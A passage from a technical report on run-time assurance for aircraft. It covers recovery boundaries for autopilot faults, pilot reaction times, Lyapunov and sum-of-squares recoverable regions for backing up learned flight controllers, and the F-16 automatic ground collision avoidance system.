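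If the recovery starts immediately, the aircraft rolls through another 20²/(2 × 40) = 5 degrees before the roll stops. The recovery must therefore start by a bank angle of 55 degrees.

With a half-second delay at a steady roll rate, the aircraft rolls 20 × 0.5 = 10 degrees and then needs the same 5 degrees to stop. The largest safe bank angle at the start of the delay is 45 degrees.

If the faulty autopilot accelerates the roll at 40 degrees per second squared during the delay, the aircraft rolls through 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 40 × 0.5² = 15 degrees and reaches a roll rate of 40 degrees per second. Doubling the roll rate quadruples the stopping angle, so stopping takes 40²/(2 × 40) = 20 degrees. The process now has to begin by a bank angle of 25 degrees.

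| Case | Roll during delay | Roll while stopping | Latest bank angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate recovery | 0° | 5° | 55° |
| 0.5 s delay, steady rate | 10° | 5° | 45° |
| 0.5 s delay, roll accelerating | 15° | 20° | 25° |

The Tulsa model shows the same effect, but smaller. If the autopilot holds full control for half a second at 45 degrees per second, the boundary falls from 74.5 degrees to about 61. Half a second of sensing, deciding and switching before the autopilot disconnects therefore lowers the boundary much more than half a second of pilot hesitation afterwards. ASTM requires designers to quantify these sensing, deciding and switching delays.

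This part of the analysis applies directly to a learned controller. A designer with no evidence about how the controller behaves must assume that it will apply full control in the wrong direction until the monitor disconnects it.

### How long pilots take

Half a second is very fast for a pilot who was not expecting to take over. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) reports an FAA experiment with the fault closest to the one in the example. Twenty-four pilots flew a simulated Piper Malibu, a single-engine aircraft, whose roll servo suddenly drove the ailerons to full deflection. The aircraft rolled at 12 to 15 degrees per second. The pilots first reacted after 3.2 seconds on average, and the fastest took 1.1. Half had disconnected the autopilot within 3.1 seconds and almost 80 per cent within 5, but one took 43. Certification tests of the time in effect gave the pilot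 four seconds, one to notice the fault and three more before acting. In that time, an unopposed roll at 15 degrees per second reaches 60 degrees of bank.

In the invented example, a steady roll would cover 62 degrees in 3.1 seconds, which is more than the distance from wings level to the limit, so a typical pilot who had to spot the fault unaided could not protect the aircraft.

The integrity verifier would improve on this because it disconnects the autopilot itself. Pilots would no longer have to choose between disconnecting the autopilot and fighting it by hand, a choice many made badly. In an earlier round of the same research, Beringer and Harris used a gentler roll fault of 6 degrees per second. The 18 pilots whose first response was to disconnect the autopilot took 5.9 seconds on average. Ten others fought it by hand first, and half of them took at least 23 seconds to disconnect it.

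The pilot still has to notice the disconnection and respond correctly. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, found little published data on this. In simulator studies of one aircraft from the early 1980s, pilots needed two or three seconds to detect an alert calling for immediate action, five or six to decide what to do and one or two to start doing it. The researchers concluded that designers should allow eight to eleven seconds. Pilots respond faster when they are prepared, averaging under two seconds in a test of a collision warning system that gave a caution 40 seconds before the command to manoeuvre. Cardosi and colleagues regard simulator results as a best case.

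Slow faults give a pilot much less to react to. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. With the autopilot engaged, the pilots took 20 seconds on average to notice that one engine was gradually losing power. When ice slowly made the elevator less effective, they took 78 seconds, and eight of the 20 noticed only when the aircraft began to stall. The autopilot had been moving the control column steadily forward to compensate. Pilots who had their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier, on average, than those who didn't.

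Icing is a difficult case for the verifier, because disconnecting an autopilot that is holding the nose down makes the aircraft immediately start to pitch up. Van den Eijkel and colleagues point out that such a disconnection can suddenly make control harder and startle the pilot into responding inappropriately. The Tulsa model doesn't represent this case, since in that model the aircraft is always easier to control after the autopilot disconnects.

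Assuming the pilot applies the right control is also optimistic. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* reports an experiment in which airline pilots had to take control when an autopilot-off alert sounded, then roll the aircraft level by instruments. A false sensation of banking made wrong responses more likely. Full control in the wrong direction has the same effect, while it lasts, as the faulty autopilot in the last row of the invented example.

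Evidence from real flights is scarce. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a MITRE project to measure pilots' responses from 16,000 airline flight records. MITRE runs the FAA's research and development centre, and one of its engineers says designers had previously relied on estimates or rules of thumb. The records come from airline crews, who train far more than most private pilots.

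Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) still considers such faults a problem for private pilots. In May 2026 it extended a safety notice, *Autopilots and Trim Runaways in General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), to cover organisations that manage or maintain the aircraft. In one real trim fault the CAA describes, a pilot in commercial training who had already studied the malfunction took 15 to 20 seconds to work out what was happening and most of a minute to resolve it.

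All these pilots were dealing with conventional autopilots or ordinary aircraft faults. A learned controller could fail in ways no pilot has practised, so these times are probably optimistic estimates for it.

### What a roll-only model leaves out

In the Tulsa model, an aircraft whose roll coasts to a stop at 80 degrees of bank is safe and stays safe with no pilot input. A real aircraft would need a load factor of 5.8 to hold altitude at that angle, well beyond the 3.8 for which most light aircraft are designed. Without that much lift, its nose would drop, and it would descend and gain speed towards a structural limit.

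Beringer and Harris's results show the effect at smaller angles. Pilots who recovered from the runaway roll servo reached 38 degrees of bank and lost 96 feet on average. A failed attitude indicator was harder to spot because it led the autopilot to bank the aircraft slowly, and pilots reached 48 degrees and lost 292 feet. A roll-only boundary would classify all of these states as recoverable, even a few hundred feet above the ground.

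Damping and control power are also constants in the model, although both vary with airspeed in a real aircraft, and ailerons can lose much of their effect near the stall. Skoog and Hook expect that a realistic model with all axes coupled will probably have no formula for its boundary, and that engineers will need numerical methods such as reachability computation. They add that a flight computer works in discrete time steps with rounded numbers, so even the simple formula needs a margin for error.

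### The Cessna R182 envelope

For a real aircraft, the project set the limits by judgement instead of equations. Adaptive Aerospace Group, which flies a 1979 Cessna R182 as a test aircraft, proposed limits for a version of the verifier that it called the autopilot integrity monitor. Because the autopilot disconnects with little or no warning, the limits were meant to keep the aircraft out of any state that the pilot would find hard to recognise or recover from. Autopilots fly only gentle manoeuvres, so the limits could be tight without interfering with normal autopilot use.

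| Parameter | Proposed limit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed, flaps up or 10° | 80 knots | 20 knots above the stall with flaps up |
| Minimum speed, flaps 20° | 65 knots | normal final approach is at 75 |
| Minimum speed, flaps 40° | 60 knots | normal final approach is at 65 |
| Maximum speed, gear and flaps up | 160 knots | maximum structural cruising speed |
| Maximum speed, gear down or flaps 10° | 135 knots | 5 knots below the limit for that setting |
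| Maximum speed, flaps 20° or 40° | 90 knots | 5 knots below the limit for that setting |
| Bank angle | 30° | easy to recover from; allows normal turns |
| Pitch angle | 15° up, 5° down | 5° above the lift-off attitude; conservative |
| Load factor | 0.75 to 1.25 | a level 30° turn plus about 0.1 |
| Time to reach a speed limit | 5 seconds | provisional; warning at 8 seconds |

The company offered these as initial thoughts, and several need more work. The 80-knot minimum is above the aircraft's best gliding speed, so the monitor could disconnect the autopilot during a glide after an engine failure, when the pilot is busiest. Every speed limit in the table depends on flap position, but most small aircraft have no sensor for it, so the company suggested a second version of the logic for aircraft without one.

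The bank limit seems sound given how long pilots take to respond. A runaway servo rolling the aircraft at 15 degrees per second from wings level would reach 30 degrees in two seconds, before the average pilot in Beringer and Harris's simulator had reacted. If the Cessna's roll damping were like the Tulsa model's, the aircraft would then coast only another 7.5 degrees. The company also considered a tighter limit, 5 degrees more than the bank needed for a standard turn of 3 degrees per second. At 80 knots that would be about 17 degrees, but the monitor would have to recalculate it as the speed changed.

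The speed rule leaves less margin. The pilot hears a warning eight seconds before the aircraft would reach a speed limit and gets control three seconds later. Eight seconds is the shortest warning that the older alert studies recommended. The company said the times needed research.

The Cessna already carried many of the necessary instruments. Its main flight display supplied airspeed, attitude and heading, and satellite receivers supplied position. A probe on the wing strut measured airspeed and angle of attack 100 times a second. The company had tested its own method of estimating angle of attack from the display's data and was still developing sensors for the control surfaces.

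The monitor was only a proposal. The aircraft's existing autopilot was certified but ignored airspeed, so it could stall the aircraft by holding a climb that the engine could not sustain. The company planned to install a second, uncertified autopilot, whose manufacturer had agreed to make it misbehave on purpose. It also planned to add a relay that would let the monitor disconnect whichever autopilot was in control. A later version of the monitor would try to correct the autopilot's commands before disconnecting it.

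In those flights, a research test pilot would have taken over from the autopilot. *Managing the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2023) reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. A hand-over that worked well for the company's test pilot could still come too late for the private owners who were meant to buy the system.

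## Lyapunov regions for an F-16 automatic landing controller

Skoog and Hook could put the edge of the recoverable region into one formula because their model aircraft only rolled. A real aircraft on approach has about ten states, and they are coupled. For example, lowering the nose raises the speed, which changes the lift and so the rate of descent. With this many states, it is impractical to find R by simulating the recovery from every point on a grid over the state space. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* that for 11 states, with 100 values of each and a microsecond per simulation, this would take 317 million years. A year of computing would allow about 17 values of each state, or one about every 20 degrees for an angle.

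Seto, Ferreira and Marz, at the Software Engineering Institute, used linear matrix inequalities to design a baseline controller for the automatic landing of an F-16. In a Simplex architecture, the baseline controller is the recovery controller. Linear matrix inequalities are constraints in an optimisation problem whose solution supplies both the controller and a region from which it can recover. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) cites the F-16 landing to show how complicated a system the method can handle. The baseline controller involves no machine learning, but its recoverable region would be the same if it backed up a learned controller.

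### Lyapunov functions and ellipsoids

A Lyapunov function V(x) assigns a number to every state x. It is zero at the controller's target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the controller is running. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl behaves like this, since friction can only reduce it. For an aircraft on approach, the target is a steady descent along the glide path, and x lists the deviations from it.

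Close to the target, the aircraft's motion is roughly linear: dx/dt = Fx + Gu, where u is the control input and F and G are matrices of constants. If the recovery controller sets u = Kx, the motion becomes dx/dt = Ax, with A = F + GK. The usual candidate for V is a quadratic,

V(x) = x'Px,

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row (and transposes a matrix) and P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every x except zero. The states with x'Px ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid. Differentiating V along the aircraft's path gives

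dV/dt = x'(A'P + PA)x.

If A'P + PA is negative definite, the right-hand side is negative for every nonzero x, so V is always falling. To leave the ellipsoid, the aircraft would have to cross V = 1 while V is rising, which is impossible. The ellipsoid is therefore an invariant set. This argument covers every starting point in the ellipsoid for all future time, whereas a simulation covers one starting point for a finite time.

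### Turning limits into constraints on P

The ellipsoid must also lie inside the safety limits. Suppose a limit has the form |c'x| ≤ d, where c picks out a state or a combination of states. The largest value of c'x anywhere in the ellipsoid is √(c'P⁻¹c), so the aircraft respects the limit as long as

c'P⁻¹c ≤ d².

Actuator limits work the same way. The controller commands Kx, so the condition KP⁻¹K' ≤ u_max² ensures that this command never exceeds what the actuators can deliver.

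Engineers then search for the largest ellipsoid that meets all these conditions. Its volume is proportional to √det(P⁻¹), so they write W = P⁻¹ and maximise the determinant of W. If they have not yet chosen the gains K, they also write Y = KW, and the stability condition becomes

FW + WF' + GY + Y'G' is negative definite.

This is a linear matrix inequality because the unknowns W and Y appear only in linear terms and the resulting matrix must be negative definite. The limits can be written in a similar form. The problem is then convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally optimal. The gains are K = YW⁻¹.

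The engineers do all of this before flight. In the air, the monitor only evaluates x'Px and compares the result with a threshold. For ten states, x'Px has 55 coefficients.

### A two-state approach

Take an invented aircraft with only two states: its height h above the glide path, in metres, and the rate v at which that height is changing, in metres per second. The recovery controller commands a vertical acceleration u = −0.25h − v. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the path, and the controls can produce at most 3 metres per second squared in either direction. In matrix form, with rows separated by semicolons,

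A = [0, 1; −0.25, −1].

A first guess might be P = [1.5, 1; 1, 2]/16. Multiplying out gives

A'P + PA = [−0.5, 0; 0, −2]/16,

which is negative definite, so the ellipse is invariant. Inside it, the commanded acceleration peaks at exactly 3 metres per second squared, but the height error never exceeds 4 metres. The guess is valid and wasteful.

For the same controller, the largest ellipse is

V = (h/10)² + (u/3)² ≤ 1,

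or P = [0.0169, 0.0278; 0.0278, 0.1111]. It reaches both limits and has about 2.7 times the area. Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres high and still climbing away at 0.4 metres per second. The controller commands −2.4 metres per second squared, so u/3 is −0.8 and V is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. The monitor would treat this state as unrecoverable. In fact, the aircraft would rise only a few centimetres further before coming back.

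### How much the ellipsoid leaves out

That state is in a corner, near both limits at once, and ellipsoids cover corners poorly. If the controls must never saturate (reach their maximum), the recoverable states in the example fill almost the whole parallelogram between the height and acceleration limits. The best ellipse covers 79 per cent of the parallelogram, the same share as the largest circle in a square. This share falls quickly as states are added. The volumes that Bak and colleagues tabulate imply that the largest ball in a cube fills 8 per cent of it in six dimensions and 0.25 per cent in ten.

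Those percentages make the loss look worse than it is. A ten-dimensional box shrunk evenly to 0.25 per cent of its volume still has sides 55 per cent as long. The ellipsoid can also reach each limit separately. It loses the states in which several quantities are near their limits together, and how much that matters depends on how often the learned controller flies the aircraft there.

Forbidding saturation causes a separate loss of recoverable states. If the example aircraft is on the glide path but climbing at 4 metres per second, the controller commands 4 metres per second squared but gets only 3. The height error peaks at about 3 metres, well within the limit, yet the initial state is outside the ellipse. Bak and colleagues used simulation to estimate the combined loss for a four-state inverted pendulum with saturating controls. The best possible region was 247 per cent larger than the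 ellipsoid, which therefore held about 29 per cent of the recoverable states.

The trigger threshold must then lie inside the ellipsoid. Bak and colleagues describe a buffer wide enough to allow for every possible command during one control cycle. If the example's monitor and switch take 0.2 seconds and the learned controller can apply full control throughout, an ellipse three-quarters as wide, with 56 per cent of the area, is small enough to serve as the threshold. The same reduction in width would leave less than 6 per cent of the volume of a ten-dimensional ellipsoid, so for an aircraft with many states, a faster monitor may add more usable volume than a better-shaped region would.

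### Sum-of-squares regions

A polynomial of higher degree can follow the corners more closely. For the example aircraft,

V = (h/10)⁴ + (u/3)⁴

is also a Lyapunov function, and V ≤ 1 describes a square with rounded corners. The table compares the three regions. The middle column gives the share of the parallelogram that each one covers, and the last gives the value of V when the aircraft is 8 metres high and climbing at 0.4 metres per second.

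| Region | Share covered | V at the test state |
|---|---|---|
| First ellipse | 30% | 6.42, rejected |
| Largest ellipse | 79% | 1.28, rejected |
| Fourth-degree region | 93% | 0.82, accepted |

Proving that such a V always decreases is difficult because it is very hard to decide whether a general polynomial is ever negative. A sum of squares, however, is never negative. As Lai (2020) notes, a polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as z'Qz, where z is a vector of simpler polynomial terms and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix (one for which z'Qz is never negative). Finding Q again means solving a linear matrix inequality.

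To certify a region, engineers look for a polynomial s(x) that is a sum of squares and also makes

−dV/dt − s(x)(1 − V)

a sum of squares. Wherever V ≤ 1, the second term only subtracts, so dV/dt cannot be positive. The method accepts any polynomial model of the aircraft, including a nonlinear one. Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas built such a model of the pitching and climbing motion of NASA's Generic Transport Model, a scale aircraft, and used polynomial optimisation to estimate regions of attraction around trim, the steady flight condition. A region of attraction is the set of states from which the aircraft returns to that condition.

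Two things limit the method. V and s multiply each other, so the problem is no longer convex when both are unknown, and solvers usually hold one fixed while improving the other. The matrices also grow quickly. With ten states, a quadratic V needs a 10 × 10 matrix, a general fourth-degree V needs 66 × 66, and a derivative of degree six needs 286 × 286. *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models* (Sel, Koruturk and Sayar, 2025) instead enlarges the region for nonlinear systems in general by combining changes of coordinates with Lyapunov functions made of several quadratic pieces.

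In *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation*, Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues numerically compute the largest set of states from which some permitted control could keep a landing aircraft safe during descent, flare and touchdown, without assuming a shape for the set. No recovery controller could keep a larger set safe, so the result is useful for checking how much of the safe region an ellipsoid leaves out. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of states. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) reports that people have used one standard tool for this kind of calculation mainly on systems with two to four continuous states.

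### When the aircraft differs from the model

The invariance proof applies only to the linearised model, defined by the matrix A. Linearisation introduces an error by discarding terms that grow roughly with the square of the distance from trim. The optimisation does not account for this error, so maximising the ellipsoid extends the region towards states where the model is least accurate. Engineers therefore need to check afterwards that V still falls throughout the ellipsoid under the full nonlinear equations, and shrink the ellipsoid if it does not.

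The trim condition changes when the aircraft flares, so the descent controller must bring the aircraft into the flare controller's Lyapunov region. The safety limits also tighten as the aircraft descends. Being 10 metres below the glide path is tolerable at an altitude of 300 metres but fatal at 8 metres. An ellipsoid that is invariant for fixed limits therefore doesn't prove that the aircraft will stay safe once the limits have moved inside it.

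A gust adds an acceleration that the model omits. In the two-state example, a steady disturbance of w metres per second squared moves the aircraft's resting point 4w metres off the path, where the controller's correction balances the disturbance. That point reaches the edge of the largest ellipse at about 1.9 metres per second squared. As long as the gust stays below this level, steady or not, V still falls everywhere on the edge and the ellipse remains invariant, but above it invariance is no longer guaranteed. A designer can include the largest expected gust in the optimisation from the start, which results in a smaller region or a more aggressive controller.

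Errors in the model of the controls can be harder to notice. If the example's controls produced only a quarter of the predicted acceleration, the aircraft would still return to the glide path eventually, and a test pilot might call it stable. But V would rise at some points on the edge of the ellipse, so the aircraft could leave the region on the way back. It takes an error that large to break the proof in this example. A tightly tuned controller with ten coupled states may have much less margin.

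Hobbs and colleagues recommend replacing the single model with a range of models that covers the expected error, and proving invariance for all of them. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes several versions of Simplex that do something similar. L1-Simplex estimates and compensates for bounded error in a linear model, RSimplex handles nonlinear error, and Net-Simplex allows for bounded network delay. All three still use Lyapunov functions to define their recovery regions. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha consider physical damage, which can change the aircraft's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Keeping the learned controller's software separate from the recovery controller's does not help, because both controllers fly the same damaged aircraft.

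### The Air Force studies of adaptive flight control

An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight, so it is impossible to test every version beforehand. The US Air Force Research Laboratory took up run-time assurance partly for that reason. In a 2013 study, Clark and colleagues survey ways of setting the boundary.

A barrier certificate is similar to a Lyapunov function. It is a function B(x) that is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increases along the aircraft's path, so the aircraft cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. Sum-of-squares software can search for B, and the proof can include bounded disturbances. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B does not require a steady condition for the aircraft to settle into, so it suits manoeuvres such as a flare or a collision avoidance turn.

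Clark and colleagues also address a weakness of simulation: the aircraft may be in a state between two grid points. If engineers can find a function that bounds how far apart two flights drift, one simulated flight with enough margin shows that all the flights that start near it are also safe. A finite number of simulations can then cover a whole region.

In the worked example, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. An offline calculation finds the states that lead to a conflict if the manoeuvring aircraft carries on, turns left or turns right. Some states are safe only with a left turn, others only with a right turn, and some are unsafe whatever the aircraft does. As with ASTM's recovery functions, the monitor must also pick the correct turn.

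Clark and colleagues propose that engineers derive and verify the boundary before flight, and that a monitor evaluate the switching conditions during flight. They consider the boundary calculation demanding even offline. Their study found that nobody had yet developed a common framework that engineers could implement for autonomous vehicles.

Schierman, of Barron Associates, led a three-year project to develop a run-time assurance framework, with Clark as the laboratory's programme manager. Slagel and colleagues cite the project's report, *Runtime Assurance Framework Development For Highly Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, for the basic architecture behind their proof. In his talk *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, Schierman explains that the team extended Simplex to several recovery actions and took the monitor's checks from assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component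 guarantees to do if its inputs meet certain assumptions. For instance, a guidance system might guarantee never to command more than 30 degrees of bank, and the flight control system might guarantee to follow any such command to within 3 degrees.

Engineers show before flight that the contracts hold at each level and fit together, and monitors check them during flight. For the innermost control loop, the contracts limit the overall size of the tracking errors, which are the differences between commanded and actual motion. This limit defines a ball, the simplest kind of ellipsoid. Staying inside the ball shows that the aircraft is following its commands, but engineers must still prove that the recovery controller works from every point in it.

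The contracts let the monitor locate a fault. If the bank commands are reasonable but the aircraft isn't following them, the monitor can replace the inner controller and leave the guidance alone. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues) coordinates several Simplex pairs in this way, nested, in series or in parallel. *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Aerospace Systems* (Clark, Richards and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for unmanned flight.

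### Certificates fitted to data

*Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) estimates a Lyapunov function for a scale aircraft from simulated flights that start at a finite number of states. The method needs only recorded trajectories, not the aircraft's equations, so in principle engineers could use it with flight-test data and avoid relying on an imperfect model.

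Requiring V to be a sum of squares keeps it from going negative, but a V fitted to recorded flights could still rise at a state between them. A solver therefore has to check V separately. It either proves that V falls at every state in the region or returns a state where it doesn't. The engineers add that state to the data, fit V again and repeat the check. The same loop works if V is a neural network, though the check is much harder. The solver also needs equations for the aircraft, which reintroduce the modelling errors that using flight data seemed to avoid.

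Several certificates may be enough when one covers too small a region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) characterises each of several recovery controllers before operation and uses the results to build their safe regions at run time with little computation. In path-tracking tests, the system stayed within a one-metre limit on sideways deviation, and the longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) allows a learned primary controller and produces a set of backup controllers, each for a different update interval, and a rule for switching among them. The interval matters because the proofs for the ellipsoid assume that the controller responds continuously, whereas a flight computer responds only at each update.

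## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has fielded on F-16s since 2014, repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre during flight and takes over when that path touches the terrain. It predicts recoveries in flight because fighters come near the ground at almost any speed, bank and dive angle, over varied terrain, and storing every recoverable combination would be impractical. An ellipsoid of recoverable states suits a landing controller, because the aircraft should stay close to one steady descent.

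The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, water or an obstacle before its planned touchdown. This can happen when the pilot is distracted, disoriented, or unconscious after a hard turn. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports 34 such F-16 accidents in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats Auto GCAS as an example of run-time assurance and notes that it contains no machine learning. The unverified controller is the human pilot.

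### From terrain data to handback

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights, a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on that map. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog (2009), describes how the system then lays a scan shape, either a fan or a circle, over the map and collects the height points inside it. The system sorts these points into bins by distance and keeps only the highest point in each bin, which produces a profile of height against distance.

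The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction has three phases. In the delay phase, the aircraft continues its present motion until the recovery takes effect. In the manoeuvre phase, the modelled autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The last phase is a straight climb. The model accounts for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

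The system then compares the path with the profile. As the remaining time runs out, chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up until it is clear of the terrain. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time. Otherwise, the system returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

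Until then, the pilot's commands pass through unaltered. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many collision avoidance systems as supervisors of this kind, in contrast to the filter tested on the X-62A, which blends its corrections into the pilot's commands.

### One path instead of a region

Auto GCAS checks only whether the aircraft's current state is in the recoverable region R, without calculating R's boundary. Hobbs and colleagues call a safe set defined this way implicit. Adding state variables to the model makes each prediction somewhat slower, but doesn't multiply the number of predictions as it would if R were computed on a grid.

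A computer can predict a path only for a limited time, so the predicted path has to end somewhere safe. Ending it in the climb is safe as long as the scan reaches far enough and the terrain beyond the scan doesn't rise faster than the aircraft.

Keeping only the highest point at each distance simplifies the comparison, but a peak off to one side then counts as if it were straight ahead. The walls of a narrow valley could trigger a pull-up for a pilot flying along it. A narrower scan would avoid that but might miss a ridge the aircraft is turning towards.

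Because the system checks only one path, it cannot choose a climbing turn that might clear a ridge a straight pull-up would hit. This limit matters more for aircraft that cannot climb like a fighter. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested versions with three and five paths on a Learjet and found that three were enough if all of them included a climb. A system with several paths can wait until the last one is about to fail, so it recovers from more states and intervenes later. Trombetta also recommended checking the terrain again during the manoeuvre, since the aircraft may not follow the predicted path.

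### A pull-up from a 60-degree dive

How late the system can wait depends on how much height the recovery uses. Let V be the speed, γ the dive angle below the horizontal, n the load factor and t the delay. During the delay the aircraft loses a height of V t sin γ. In a wings-level pull-up at constant speed and load factor, the dive angle shrinks at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V. Dividing the rate of descent by this rate, and integrating from the initial dive angle to level flight, gives the rest. The total height lost is

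h = V t sin γ + (V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

In April 2018, an F-16 display pilot lost consciousness in a descending half-loop and crashed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. About a second before impact, the aircraft was in a 60-degree dive at 415 knots. The board concluded that a safe recovery from that dive angle was impossible below 2,300 feet above the ground.

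With a 5-g pull and one second for the delay, the roll and the build-up of load factor, the formula gives 2,403 feet. The close agreement is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the speed gained in the dive and the board may have assumed a different load factor. The table varies one quantity at a time.

| Case | Lost in delay (ft) | Lost in pull-up (ft) | Total (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° dive, 415 knots, 5 g, 1 s | 607 | 1,796 | 2,403 |
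| Dive angle 30° | 350 | 502 | 852 |
| Speed 515 knots | 753 | 2,766 | 3,519 |
| Load factor 3 | 607 | 3,403 | 4,010 |
| Delay 2 s | 1,213 | 1,796 | 3,009 |

A gentler pull-up would be more comfortable but would have to begin 1,600 feet higher, where the pilot may still be flying normally. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) therefore requires a recovery to use the strongest command allowed and clear the ground by exactly the specified distance.

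### Why preventing collisions comes last

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists three requirements for the automatic ground collision avoidance system, in order of priority. The first is to do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second is not to interfere with low-level flight, weapons delivery, air combat or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions with the ground.

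This order makes sense because on nearly every flight the aircraft is never about to hit the ground, so any activation would be a mistake, and an abrupt 5-g pull in close formation could itself cause a crash. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, found that pilots learned to "tune out" the false warnings of earlier systems or switched the systems off. After a decade of work on the technology, controlled flight into terrain was still the Air Force's leading cause of aircraft losses. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise rank avoiding nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

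The requirements are ordered to save the most aircraft across the fleet, even if the system sometimes misses a recovery it could have made. The order also determines what the system does when the data are doubtful. Skoog's slides assign the first requirement to "integrity management" and allow a manoeuvre only when there is reasonable certainty that it will not make matters worse. Otherwise, the system leaves the aircraft to the pilot.

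### Measuring nuisance and setting buffers

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* defines a nuisance as an unnecessary, untimely or interruptive intervention. Engineers cannot test for nuisances directly, because they depend on what the pilot was about to do. They can instead compare when the system activates with when a pilot would have acted. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes Auto GCAS as manoeuvring only after the point at which a pilot would have acted.

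Skoog measures the difference as available reaction time, the seconds between the start of the recovery and the last moment when it would still succeed. If pilots on low-level flights always pull up with at least two seconds to spare, a system that waits until 1.5 seconds remain will never interrupt them.

Height would be a worse measure. At 415 knots, an extra 500-foot buffer adds 0.8 seconds in a 60-degree dive but 8 seconds in a 5-degree dive. The same buffer would therefore give little protection in the steep dive and cause constant interruptions for the pilot in the shallow one.

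The F-16 also has a version of the recovery that a disoriented pilot can trigger. Whitcomb and colleagues used it to develop nuisance criteria. It suits that purpose because a pilot can fly towards terrain and choose when to trigger the manoeuvre, and engineers can then compare that time with the automatic one. In 1998, Huffman and colleagues had known of only one criterion for separating valid warnings from nuisances.

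The buffer between the predicted path and the terrain has to cover errors in navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot's flying. The first objective of Skoog's flight tests was to measure how much each contributed to the total error. If the three errors are at most 50, 60 and 40 feet, for example, adding them gives a buffer of 150 feet. If they are independent, an engineer might instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 88 feet. In a 5-degree dive at 415 knots, the smaller buffer delays activation by about one second. But the errors may not be independent, because a navigation error can also make the system read the wrong part of the map.

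In an early test programme that FlightGlobal described, the pilot chose the minimum height above the terrain for each mission. According to Fabara, engineers adjusted the altitude buffers, path predictions and recoveries after the 2010 tests to protect against more accidents and reduce nuisances.

### Simulation and flight tests

Simulation did much of the work, but it is not independent evidence. Skoog's team planned to simulate every run before flying it, use the flights to validate the simulation, and collect data where the simulation was poor. (Academic researchers have since built a public F-16 model on which outsiders can test recoveries.)

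The first flight evidence came from the AFTI/F-16, an experimental aircraft. In 22 years of development, it made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog adds that the system prevented the loss of the test aircraft in 1995.

The project that led to the fielded version ran flight tests in 2009 and 2010. The planned tests covered speeds from 200 knots to the maximum, included vertical dives and inverted flight, and varied the terrain and the equipment carried under the wings. Over smooth terrain, the first runs left at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. Later runs reduced this to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, and the team stopped earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft loses about 900 feet of height in 1.5 seconds. These tests could show that the aircraft flew the predicted path, but evidence for the final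 1.5 seconds had to come from simulation.

Fabara reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in the 2010 project, while Shapiro gives 1,670 in 103 flights, with no failures. The counts may differ because, for example, only one includes recoveries that a pilot triggered. If the tests were independent and typical of real emergencies, Shapiro's figures would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one recovery in about 560 fails. Neither condition fully holds, since the team chose the runs and the crews were alert and ready to abort.

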